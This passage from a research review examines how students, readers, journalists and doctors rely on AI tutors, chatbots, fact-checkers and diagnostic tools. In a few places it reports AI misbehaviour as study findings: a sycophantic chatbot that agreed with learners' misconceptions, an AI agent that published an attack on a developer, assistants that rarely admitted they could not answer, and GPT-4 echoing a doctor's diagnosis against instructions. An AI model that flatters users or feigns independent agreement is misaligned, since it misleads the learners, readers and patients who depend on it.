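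A little evidence suggests that such gains last longer. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, combined an AI tutor with practice in which students had to get three answers right in a row. The practice rule alone did not improve scores on a delayed test. With the AI tutor included, scores rose slightly, mostly on material students had practised, but the gain was marginally significant.

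### Whether learners notice wrong answers

An AI tutor that asks good questions can still be wrong, and beginners have trouble noticing when it is. Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) describes an experiment in which Tiffany Li and colleagues planted factual errors in a chatbot that taught introductory statistics. The 177 learners had an online textbook and a search engine, and were offered a small bonus for reporting problems with a button under each reply. On average, they had about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error.

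Learners who encountered chatbot errors got 25% to 30% of the affected practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none. Some may have noticed an error without reporting it, but these scores suggest that most were misled.

Many learners had a rule of looking something up if the chatbot contradicted what they already knew. This works for a statistician, but a beginner who knows almost nothing about the subject will rarely notice a contradiction, and one with a false belief may see one where the chatbot is right. Learners who knew less about statistics beforehand lost more accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. Li suggests keeping such chatbots for later in a course, when students have learned the basics and are revising for a test.

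That advice seems to conflict with the Berlin trial, in which students who knew less gained more from AI. The two are compatible if the AI is nearly always right. Beginners can learn the most from a correct explanation but are also the least able to spot a false one, so how early to introduce a chatbot depends on how often it makes mistakes in that subject.

A chatbot can also leave a student's mistake uncorrected by agreeing with it. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) tested two chatbots with 24 people who were novices at the task. One chatbot was more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with what they said. Participants using it corrected fewer of their misconceptions and followed bad advice more often, although they relied on the chatbot about as much overall. Most did not notice the sycophancy. The study is small, but it suggests that comparing an answer with what they already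 believe may not reliably protect students.

### Feedback from a teacher or a machine

When AI feedback is accurate, it seems to teach about as well as a person's. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people practised mathematics with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Gains did not differ significantly between the ChatGPT and tutor groups, but this does not establish that they were equivalent, because a study of this size could miss a moderate difference.

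*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial of LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, in five British secondary schools. When a student's answer revealed a misunderstanding, the student entered a text chat with what appeared to be a human tutor. In some sessions, LearnLM drafted the messages and a human tutor checked each one before sending it. According to Oreopoulos and Low, students in those sessions did at least as well as students whose tutors wrote everything themselves.

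The students thought they were talking to a person, so the trial shows that the AI's messages were good but not how students would have treated them if they had known the source. In the medical experiments, people rated the same advice somewhat lower when they thought it came from an AI. Students who discount a correction in the same way might not act on it. An experiment could test this by labeling comments on students' essays as coming from either a person or an AI. The changes students made in their next drafts would be more informative than their ratings of how useful the comments were.

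The human tutors approved the vast majority of LearnLM's drafts without edits and came to see it as reliable. As with the Chinese specialists who rarely disagreed with PreA, this could mean that the drafts were good or that the tutors seldom questioned them.

AI suggestions may help the least experienced teachers most. Oreopoulos and Low cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which tutors who saw suggestions from an LLM during lessons raised the share of topics their students mastered by four percentage points. The least experienced tutors improved most. They would probably also find it hardest to spot a bad suggestion.

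Marking raises a similar problem, except that an essay rarely has one correct grade. Suppose a teacher would have given an essay 60 out of 100 on her own, but she sees the software's suggestion of 70 first and settles on 66. Her weight of advice is 0.6. If 60 was fair, the suggestion has added six marks, and she is unlikely to notice because 66 is also defensible.

In Contractor and Reyes's study, three or four people and an LLM scored each essay separately, and the researchers averaged the human and AI scores. A school could also keep the two judgments separate by hiding the software's grade until the teacher had entered hers. If the grades were far apart, she would know to look at the essay again. But she would have to mark every essay herself, which is the work many schools would hope to avoid.

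### Detectors and denials

Teachers also have to decide whether to believe software that labels a student's essay as AI-written. They usually can't check the label, because the software gives a score without a reason they can examine. If the student denies using AI, the teacher has to choose between believing the student and believing the software.

Some detectors are now very accurate in tests. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2025 evaluation by Jabarian and Imas in which a commercial detector, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse. Contractor and Reyes then ran Pangram on their own students' essays. It flagged 6.6% of the text by supervised students who were not allowed to use AI.

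That figure is not a false-positive rate, because a few of those students may have used AI anyway. Contractor and Reyes also suggest that some people naturally write like an LLM, perhaps from reading so much LLM text. The researchers couldn't tell which explanation was right even with supervisors in the room, and a teacher reading an essay written at home has much less evidence.

Even a low rate of false positives can produce many false accusations if few students cheat. The table gives invented figures for 10,000 essays and a detector that catches 90% of AI-written ones.

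| Essays written by AI | False-positive rate | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1% | 1,800 | 80 | 4% |
| 2,000 | 5% | 1,800 | 400 | 18% |
| 200 | 1% | 180 | 98 | 35% |
| 200 | 5% | 180 | 490 | 73% |

A flag from the same detector is much stronger evidence of AI use in a class where AI wrote 20% of the essays than in one where it wrote 2%. A teacher who reads that a detector is "99% accurate" and concludes that a flagged student is 99% likely to be guilty ignores how common AI use is in the class.

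The risk also grows over a degree. If a student hands in 40 honest essays and each has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, she has about a one in three chance of getting at least one. But the errors probably aren't independent. If a detector reacts to students' natural writing styles, it will flag the same few students repeatedly and never flag most of the others. A second flag would then look like confirmation to a teacher, although it might only repeat the first mistake.

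A student whose text is correctly flagged as AI-written may still have learned the material. Pangram flagged 86% of the text from students who had AI do the work and 21% of the text from those who mainly asked it for explanations, and the second group did well on the tests. A better check is to ask the student to explain her argument or write about the same subject under supervision. In Contractor and Reyes's second session, where nobody could use AI, the groups no longer differed in how much of their text was flagged, and the essays showed what each student knew. Supervised writing takes more of a teacher's time, but she can judge the result herself.

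### Effects that last

Most of these experiments tested students within minutes or a week. The closest thing to long-term evidence is *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics program. Several of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, the publisher that runs ALEKS. The study compared word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which students solve by moving points and lines on the screen.

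In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. Response times on word problems also fell in unsupervised placement tests but not in supervised ones, a pattern that is hard to explain without AI.

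The evidence that students remember less is weaker. In supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% compared with graph problems. A student who would once have had a 60% chance of being right would now have about a 53% chance. The estimate is based on 6,698 answers, with a 95% interval of a 2% to 44% fall.

The odds instead rose sharply in unsupervised tests, and Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI could produce both results. But the odds may have risen only because students used AI during the unsupervised tests, and something else, such as weaker reading skills after the pandemic, could have made word problems harder in the supervised tests. The records don't show which students used AI, so the researchers couldn't check whether those who relied on it most forgot the most.

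In a Chinese study by Strömberg and colleagues (2026), which Contractor and Reyes summarise, secondary students who used AI did worse in exams mainly if they were among the fastest to finish their homework. Those who used AI but took as long as students without it scored the same. This fits the idea that AI does harm when it replaces students' own work, though fast finishers may differ from slow ones in other ways.

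*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools many experiments, found that the effect of AI did not vary significantly with how long students used it. This finding provides little evidence about whether the effect lasts, because an exam on the last day of a twelve-week course doesn't measure what students remember a year later.

A multi-year study would have trouble keeping a control group away from AI, since students have it at home. Researchers could more realistically assign whole schools to different ways of using it, such as an ordinary chatbot or a tutor that withholds answers, and record how much students use other AI outside class. Teachers would need to stay in one group throughout. The British researchers note that tutors who picked up ideas from LearnLM could have used them in their other sessions, which would hide some of the difference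 between the groups.

The study would need supervised tests months after each course ended, and results from the next course that builds on it, because a student who never really learned fractions may not struggle until she reaches algebra. The study should also give students a mixture of right and wrong AI answers each year and record how often they follow each kind. A student could forget how to solve a quadratic equation but still remember to check an answer by substituting it back in, and that may be the more useful skill for someone who will use AI all her life.

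## Journalists and news readers: whether AI takes over the checking of facts

Someone who believes a false news story may never find out it was false, because few readers can phone a minister or visit an earthquake zone to check. They rely on reporters, editors and professional fact-checkers to do that for them. AI could take over this work if readers start asking chatbots what is true, or if journalists leave the checking to AI.

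### Readers who ask a chatbot

In the Reuters Institute's yearly survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, 10% said they used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% in 2025 (*Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news*, 2026). Use was higher among the youngest respondents (17%). It was also higher among the keenest followers of news (18%), and only 1% of all respondents called AI their main source of news, so most users are probably adding chatbots to their other sources.

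Only 20% of people surveyed said they trust news from chatbots, while 37% said they trust most news most of the time. Among chatbot users, 44% trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Users may still trust news outlets as much or more, because the 37% describes everyone in the survey, and chatbot users follow the news more closely, which may make them more trusting of outlets than other people are.

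Estimates of use also depend heavily on the question. *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (The Online Citizen, 2026) reports the Reuters Institute's finding that 4% of people in the UK use standalone chatbots for news each week, the lowest share of any country surveyed. Yet Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, found that one in five Britons use AI to access news (Ponsford, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*, 2026). A survey that counted the AI summaries above search results as well as standalone chatbots would find many more users than the Reuters Institute did.

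*AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that 38% of people in the nine countries surveyed for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* had used AI to get information in general in the past week, up from 24% in 2025. Only 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI. Some people also get AI news without asking for it. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 20% had seen a bullet-point AI summary of news in the past week.

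About a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them whether a news source is reliable. They make up only about 3% of everyone surveyed, but they are asking chatbots to judge the outlets that would normally check the chatbots' claims.

News users also say they check chatbots fairly often. In 27 markets, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and nearly half of those users (4% of all respondents) said they always or often click through to the original story. Chatbot users were also more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they clicked to verify something. But people tend to overstate such habits in surveys, and very few searchers click through from Google's AI summaries.

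### How often the answers are wrong

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the largest test of AI answers about news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions came from audiences and included "Is Trump starting a trade war?" Journalists then rated 2,709 answers on their accuracy, sources and context, whether they separated opinion from fact, and whether they attributed opinions to the broadcaster that it hadn't expressed.

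They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Only 20% had a significant problem with accuracy, though people often quote the 45% figure as if nearly half of the answers were false. Problems with sources were the most common, at 31%. An answer might cite a page that didn't support it, or cite nothing. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, compared with about 34% for the other three assistants combined.

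Some answers contained several errors. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a joke from a satirical radio segment as evidence, altered the quotation, and linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of this material.

The study's design may have made sourcing look worse than it is in everyday use. Each question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Few ordinary users would ask for this, and it gave the assistants an extra way to fail. The raters also worked for organisations that compete with AI for readers, and they didn't rate human-written answers for comparison.

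Even so, the assistants rarely warned readers when they couldn't answer a question. They declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes questions the broadcasters added. They did worst on fast-moving stories, where readers are least likely to know the answer already. Nearly half of the answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

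Such errors can also hurt the outlet that the AI cites. In a separate BBC survey, 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of it contained mistakes.

The assistants had improved since the BBC's first study, published in February 2025. Among answers that BBC journalists rated, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. The EBU said it hoped to continue the research on a rolling basis, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 results in July 2026. The 45% figure therefore describes free products from mid-2025, whose models are now several generations old.

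In a smaller test of newer systems, reported in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026 and analysed their answers to 22 of the questions. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about sensitive topics such as asylum support. But chatbots sometimes gave outdated figures as current, or described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports a similar pattern in other audits, where chatbots got facts right but failed on context and judgement. A reader who looks up one fact from such an answer will find it correct, but may not notice what the answer left out.

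### What an AI verdict does to belief

The best-known experiment on AI fact-checking used a much weaker model. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 published political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw only the headlines, while others also saw a fact check from either human fact-checkers or ChatGPT 3.5. The researchers asked half of the participants which headlines they believed and the rest which they would share.

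ChatGPT recognised nearly all of the false headlines but confirmed very few of the true ones:

| Headlines | ChatGPT said "true" | ChatGPT was unsure | ChatGPT said "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false | 0 | 2 | 18 |

DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment, the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false ones. Discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower among people who always saw ChatGPT's verdicts than among those who saw none, a difference that could be due to chance (95% interval from −10.0 to +0.9). Human fact checks raised it by 18 percentage points.

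ChatGPT did harm in two situations. When it called a true headline false, the share of people who believed the headline was 12.8 points lower. When it was unsure about a false headline, the share was 9.1 points higher, perhaps because "unsure" sounded more favourable than people's own first impression. ChatGPT mislabelled four of the 20 true headlines, which lowered average belief in true headlines by about 2.6 points (12.8 × 4/20). It was unsure about two of the 20 false headlines, which raised average belief in false headlines by about 0.9 points (9.1 × 2/20). Together these effects account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points.

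ChatGPT's warnings did little good, although it correctly flagged 18 of the 20 false headlines. The human fact checks hardly changed belief in false headlines either. They helped mainly by persuading people that true headlines were true, and ChatGPT confirmed only three of those. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether people accept a human's word more readily than an AI's, because the human checks gave clearer answers and only the AI's were labeled with their source.

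An LLM that can search the web should confirm many more true stories than ChatGPT 3.5 did, but good evidence still seems to matter a great deal. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of how well 15 LLMs could predict the ratings that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had given more than 6,000 political claims. The models did poorly, but improved when given a selection of relevant evidence.

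*Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024, revised 2026) directly compares AI with human advisers in experiments with students in Osaka. The students read Japanese news articles written by people, by an early language model called GPT-2, or partly by each. They estimated what percentage of each article a person had written, saw an adviser's estimate, and then gave a final one. The table shows the average weight of advice.

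| Adviser | When | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 2023–24 | 0.59 |
| Students in the same session | 2023–24 | 0.33 |
| Linguistic experts | 2025 | 0.55 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 2025 | 0.51 |
| Students from earlier sessions | 2025 | 0.32 |

In 2025, students relied most on experts, then on ChatGPT, and least on other students. Fu and Hanaki had expected students to rely most on ChatGPT. ChatGPT carried more weight in 2023–24 than experts did in 2025, but the earlier sessions had no expert group, so only the 2025 comparison is fair.

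The students' reliance on an adviser did not closely match its accuracy. In the earlier sessions, ChatGPT's estimates were 72.1% accurate on average and the other students' were 71.9%, yet participants gave ChatGPT's estimates nearly twice as much weight. The experts averaged 69%, though they were not paid for accuracy. Participants never learned how accurate any adviser was, so they could judge advisers only by reputation.

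This task was also about who wrote an article, not whether it was true. People and AI can both write accurate or false stories. Someone who trusts ChatGPT to recognise machine-written text might still trust a journalist more on whether a minister took a bribe.

### "@Grok, is this true?"

On the social network X, people ask AI to check facts in public. They reply to a post and tag Grok, the site's built-in chatbot, which usually answers within seconds. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted almost 1.7 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025.

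For 100 of the posts, they compared the bots' ratings with those of human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity did so 57.7% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites different figures from the same team, based on 188 posts. On those posts, Grok-3 agreed with a professional 57.9% of the time, and the professionals agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

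Grok matched a professional's rating 54.5% of the time, while a second professional would have matched it only about 60% of the time. Professionals disagree partly because many posts mix true and false claims or leave out something important. These figures suggest that Grok is somewhat less reliable than a professional on such posts, or about as reliable, depending on the version, but they don't give its error rate. It is more worrying that when both bots rated the same post, one rated it true and the other false 13.6% of the time, since at least one of them must then have misled its reader.

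In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact checks had in other research. When participants knew the source, Democrats and Republicans reacted differently to Grok's checks but not to Perplexity's. An AI, like a newspaper, can therefore have more authority with one party than with another.

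Readers often have little besides that reputation to judge by. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence. For most of these verdicts, a reader who wants to check has to find the sources independently.

Of the posts that Grok judged either true or false, it judged 51.4% true. Perplexity's model checked a sample and agreed with about four-fifths of the "true" verdicts and about four-fifths of the "false" ones, though two AIs can make the same mistake. If the verdicts are roughly right, about half of the posts people questioned were accurate. Human fact-checkers rarely publish a verdict of "true", and Community Notes, the X programme in which users write and rate corrections, can't display a note that says a post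 is accurate. Grok is therefore giving many readers confirmation that accurate posts are accurate, which was rarely available before.

Chatbots seem to be least useful when news is breaking, because there may be no reliable report for them to find. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes people turning to Grok when recycled war footage and AI-generated videos were circulating widely.

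AI can also correct beliefs that people have held for years. *Asking Grok* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers told the model to argue against the theory using facts that addressed each person's reasons for believing it. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

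This is good evidence that an AI can correct error, though perhaps not through its authority. The arguments participants read would have been just as good coming from a person. In a later experiment by Boissin and colleagues, similar conversations also reduced belief when people thought they were talking to a human expert. This looks more like persuasion than deference by the test of content-independence, although most participants probably didn't look up the facts the model gave them. Someone could also instruct a chatbot to argue for a conspiracy theory, and people who accept its facts without checking would have little protection.

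### Journalists who didn't check

Many journalists now use AI, mostly for routine work. Thurman, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Fletcher surveyed 1,004 UK journalists in 2024 for *AI Adoption by UK Journalists and their Newsrooms* (2025). They found that 56% used AI for work at least once a week, and that the most common use was transcribing or captioning recordings. A reporter who remembers an interview can often tell when a transcript is wrong, but she is less able to spot errors when she asks AI to research people or books she knows nothing about.

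In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list in which 10 of the 15 books did not exist, although most of the supposed authors were real. A freelance writer had used AI to compile the list for King Features, a company that sells ready-made articles to newspapers, and later told 404 Media that he hadn't checked it. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* also ran the list. The *Sun-Times* newsroom had not reviewed the supplement containing it, and readers found the error.

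The writer deferred to AI, while the newspapers trusted a supplier and probably didn't know that AI was involved. Lawyers who filed a paralegal's draft without reading the cases made the same mistake. An editor who searched for any three of the titles would almost certainly have found a fake, so the failure is better evidence that no editor checked them than that an editor trusted AI too much.

In February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article containing invented quotations attributed to Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer software developer. The article was about an AI agent that had published an attack on him. The reporter said he had been ill and had used AI tools to help extract quotations from Shambaugh's blog, but ended up with a chatbot's paraphrases instead of the real words. Neither he nor anyone else at the site checked the quotations against the blog before publication,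 and it was Shambaugh who noticed they were false.

The reporter covered AI, so he almost certainly knew that chatbots invent things. Knowing this wasn't enough to make him check, just as it wasn't for the lawyers who said they had run out of time. The blog post was public, so the check would have taken a minute.

In both cases, people outside the newsroom could easily notice the error. Shambaugh knew what he had written, and readers could search for a book they wanted to buy. An invented quotation from an anonymous official would be much harder to expose, so well-known failures can't show how common such errors are.

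### How to tell whether AI has replaced the checkers

If a fact-checker uses an LLM to find doubtful claims but phones the sources herself, readers are still relying on her judgement. AI would replace that judgement if she or her employer stopped making the calls and published the LLM's conclusions without checking them.

X's Community Notes programme provides the closest thing to a measurement. Indicator, a publication about online deception, describes a working paper by Zhou and Hou that used data from the three months before Grok's launch to project how active the programme would have been without the chatbot. In the three months after the launch, users requested, wrote and rated fewer notes than projected. This fits the idea that people stopped asking other users because they could ask Grok. But three months of data is little to base a projection on, and X may have changed in other ways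 at the same time.

Only 3.3% of the posts in Wack and Warren's main sample carried a visible note, so most had no human check for Grok to displace.

AI has also begun to write the notes. According to Indicator, automated writers' share of the notes that users rated helpful rose from 11% in December 2025 to about 18% in early January. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field test on X, users rated AI-written notes as more helpful than human-written ones. But people still decide which notes appear. As Columbia Journalism Review explains, a note becomes public only if users who have disagreed about other notes agree that it is helpful. Even if AI wrote every note, people would still be checking them, provided the raters looked at the evidence instead of approving whatever reads well.

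Job losses in newsrooms would by themselves be weak evidence that AI had taken over fact-checking, because newspapers were cutting editors long before ChatGPT. Researchers could instead ask newsrooms to log who checked each quotation and figure in a sample of articles, and against what, before and after introducing an AI tool. They could also plant invented quotations in drafts that won't be published and label each draft as checked by either a reporter or an AI. If editors caught fewer of the fakes when they believed an AI rather than a reporter had checked the draft, AI would have taken over part of their job without replacing them.

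As with patients, we learn the most about whom readers defer to when a chatbot and a published fact check disagree. In most experiments, however, people see only one verdict at a time.

It would also help to know whether AI checks claims itself or mainly passes on what people have found. Full Fact reports that Grok and one Gemini model correctly rejected false claims about a set of images by citing the charity's own fact checks. Researchers could put new claims to chatbots every day and compare their accuracy before and after the first human fact check appears. If the chatbots were just as accurate beforehand, they would be checking claims themselves. If they improved only afterwards, a publisher that laid off its fact-checkers because readers had switched to chatbots would make the chatbots less accurate.

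## What makes people follow AI when it is right and not when it is wrong

The easiest way to stop people following an AI's wrong answers is to make them follow fewer of its answers overall. A warning that put a doctor off chatbots altogether would protect her from their mistakes, but she would also lose all their good advice. A better remedy would have her switch to the AI's answer as often as before when it is right (her relative AI reliance) but keep her own more often when it is wrong (her relative self-reliance). Few trials report both rates, but many give enough figures to estimate roughly how a remedy changed each.

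Most of the trials used volunteers recruited online. In the trials with doctors, the doctors worked from photographs, scans or written cases instead of seeing patients, so these trials don't show that a remedy would still work in a busy clinic.

### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

A doctor who reads an AI's diagnosis first may look mainly for signs that fit it, which psychologists call anchoring. If she commits to her own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, she can compare the two.

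Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, showed 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians an AI's prediction either before or after they answered. The laypeople judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The physicians had the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph. The AI was an image classifier that was right about four times in five. Participants who answered first could revise their answer after seeing the prediction. The others saw the prediction before answering, then reconsidered with it hidden.

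Final answers were about equally accurate whether or not participants saw the AI's verdict first, but the order may have changed who followed the AI. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they were correct only on images where the AI was also right. Among laypeople, showing the AI's verdict first raised the deferential share by 8.4 percentage points on average, which was not statistically significant after adjustment. Among physicians who also read an explanation written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, it raised the share by 19 percentage points.

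In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from his university department, Columbia DBMI, Xu calls the effect on these physicians particularly strong. But the experiment split 153 physicians among eight combinations of order and display, so each group had about 19 people, and 19 percentage points is about four of them. Physicians could also be counted as deferential without deferring. Working alone, they put the right disease first only 11.5% of the time, and each saw only two or three images that the AI got wrong, so most would have got all of those wrong without any AI.

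If answering first protected people from bad advice but left their accuracy unchanged, they must have lost about as much by rejecting good advice. Answering first would then reduce reliance on all advice.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tried to make better use of the doctor's and the AI's judgments by having the AI compare them. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse a case separately from the doctor, then list where the two agreed and disagreed and criticise each diagnosis. Seventy US doctors worked through written cases, with the AI going first for some and second for others.

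The doctors scored 75% without AI, 82% when the AI's analysis came second and 85% when it came first. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95% interval 1.1 to 16). The AI alone averaged 87%, so doctors could gain by relying on it more. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites similar earlier research, in which suggestions helped doctors much more if they arrived before the doctors had formed a hypothesis.

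When doctors answered first, their score on those decisions rose in 52 cases after they read the AI's comments, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Everett and colleagues didn't plant errors in the AI's comments or separate good advice from bad, so nobody can work out how often doctors followed each kind. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the case again.

Everett and colleagues used the same cases as the 2024 trial, in which ordinary GPT-4 hardly helped doctors, and they credit their collaborative design for the better result. But about a third of the doctors in the 2024 trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new trial, so the doctors in the new trial may simply have been better at using it.

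Having the doctor go first had an unexpected side effect: the AI repeated her diagnoses more often. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of her initial diagnoses 48% of the time when she had entered them beforehand, and 3% of the time when the AI went first. The AI did this despite instructions to disregard her answer. If a doctor types her diagnosis into a chat before asking for a second opinion, the AI may therefore repeat her mistake and appear to agree with her independently, so it would be better for her to record the diagnosis where the AI can't read it.

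### Explaining the answer

The usual argument for having an AI explain itself is that a bad reason can expose a wrong answer, but an explanation can also change what people see. In one of Xu and colleagues' cases, the classifier mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation was that the two halves of the mole didn't match. Few moles are perfectly symmetrical, so a layperson who looks again will probably find some mismatch.

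The table shows how laypeople's accuracy changed, in percentage points, once they had seen the AI's verdict in each of four formats.

| Shown with the verdict | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map of the image | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Each format that helped people more when the AI was right also hurt them more when it was wrong. The explanations made laypeople follow the AI more, but didn't make them better at telling when to follow it. Because the AI was right on ten of every twelve images, accuracy still rose overall, by 7.7 points with the written explanation and 4.8 with the confidence figure alone. If people reacted the same way to a weaker AI, the written explanation would become the worse of the two once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

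The AI's mistakes barely changed the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the physicians' expertise. However, physicians who started at 11.5% accuracy could not get much less accurate, and one who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would show no change. The comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is better evidence that expertise matters, since more of the students tended to defer. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with only a prediction, but its 8-point advantage over the written explanation could be due to chance.

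Spitzer and colleagues found a more favourable result for explanations among 101 US radiologists, who diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and a scan. Some worked without AI. The rest saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. Radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI. The other two formats did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no AI.

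| Format | Cases GPT-4 got right (of 20) | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 15 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 13 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 16 | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges cover cases with both sound and faulty explanations. For the list of five, the figures refer to the top diagnosis.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did well at both following GPT-4's right diagnoses and rejecting its wrong ones, but they followed wrong diagnoses about as often as radiologists who saw no explanation. They followed more of the right ones, and GPT-4 was also right more often in that format. When the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 did equally well or badly in every format, the step-by-step group no longer had a significant advantage. GPT-4 was wrong on only four cases in that format, so the 30% rate of following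 wrong diagnoses could easily have been different with another four.

Radiologists followed correct diagnoses from the AI 94.0% of the time when its reasoning was faulty and 90.8% when it was sound. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether the diagnosis was correct, but if so, faulty reasoning should have made them less likely to follow the diagnosis. Perhaps they were judging the diagnosis itself. There is a clearer warning about the list of five diagnoses, which the researchers suggest looked so complete that radiologists stopped thinking of others.

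*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* recommends never asking models to give reasons for their answers. It cites research in which the mere presence of an explanation seemed to increase people's trust, even when its content was random. The radiology trial is some evidence against such a broad rule. An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't show how the model reached its answer, as long as the reader can check it. If the text mentions a fracture that isn't on the scan, a radiologist can see the error, though her patient probably can't.

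Written reasons may also make experts less likely to reject good advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors were more likely than people recruited online to get a question wrong when the AI's suggestion was right. The gap appeared when the AI gave only a label or highlighted parts of the text, but not when it gave written reasons alone.

Average accuracy can rise even when some experts get worse. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, adding explanations to an AI's predictions raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%, but only 34 of them improved, while 20 got worse and 22 didn't change. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations made dermatologists trust the AI more and feel more confident in their diagnoses, which would help only when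 the AI was right.

Links to sources look more promising than explanations for helping people rely on AI only when it is right. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes research in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources they could check made them rely less on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones. A source can give readers their own reason to believe an answer, but only if they open it.

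### Stating how sure the AI is

When an LLM answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. In many tests these probabilities match accuracy fairly well, so answers with a probability near 90% are right about 90% of the time. Users normally see only the text, which may sound as confident when the probability is 50% as when it is 90%.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information reaches the reader. They showed 301 people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Few participants were experts in the subjects, so most had to judge from the explanation.

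People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People were also worse than the models' own probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers then had the models rewrite their explanations to sound unsure, fairly sure or very sure. When the wording matched the model's probability, people estimated its accuracy more closely and were better at picking out the wrong answers.

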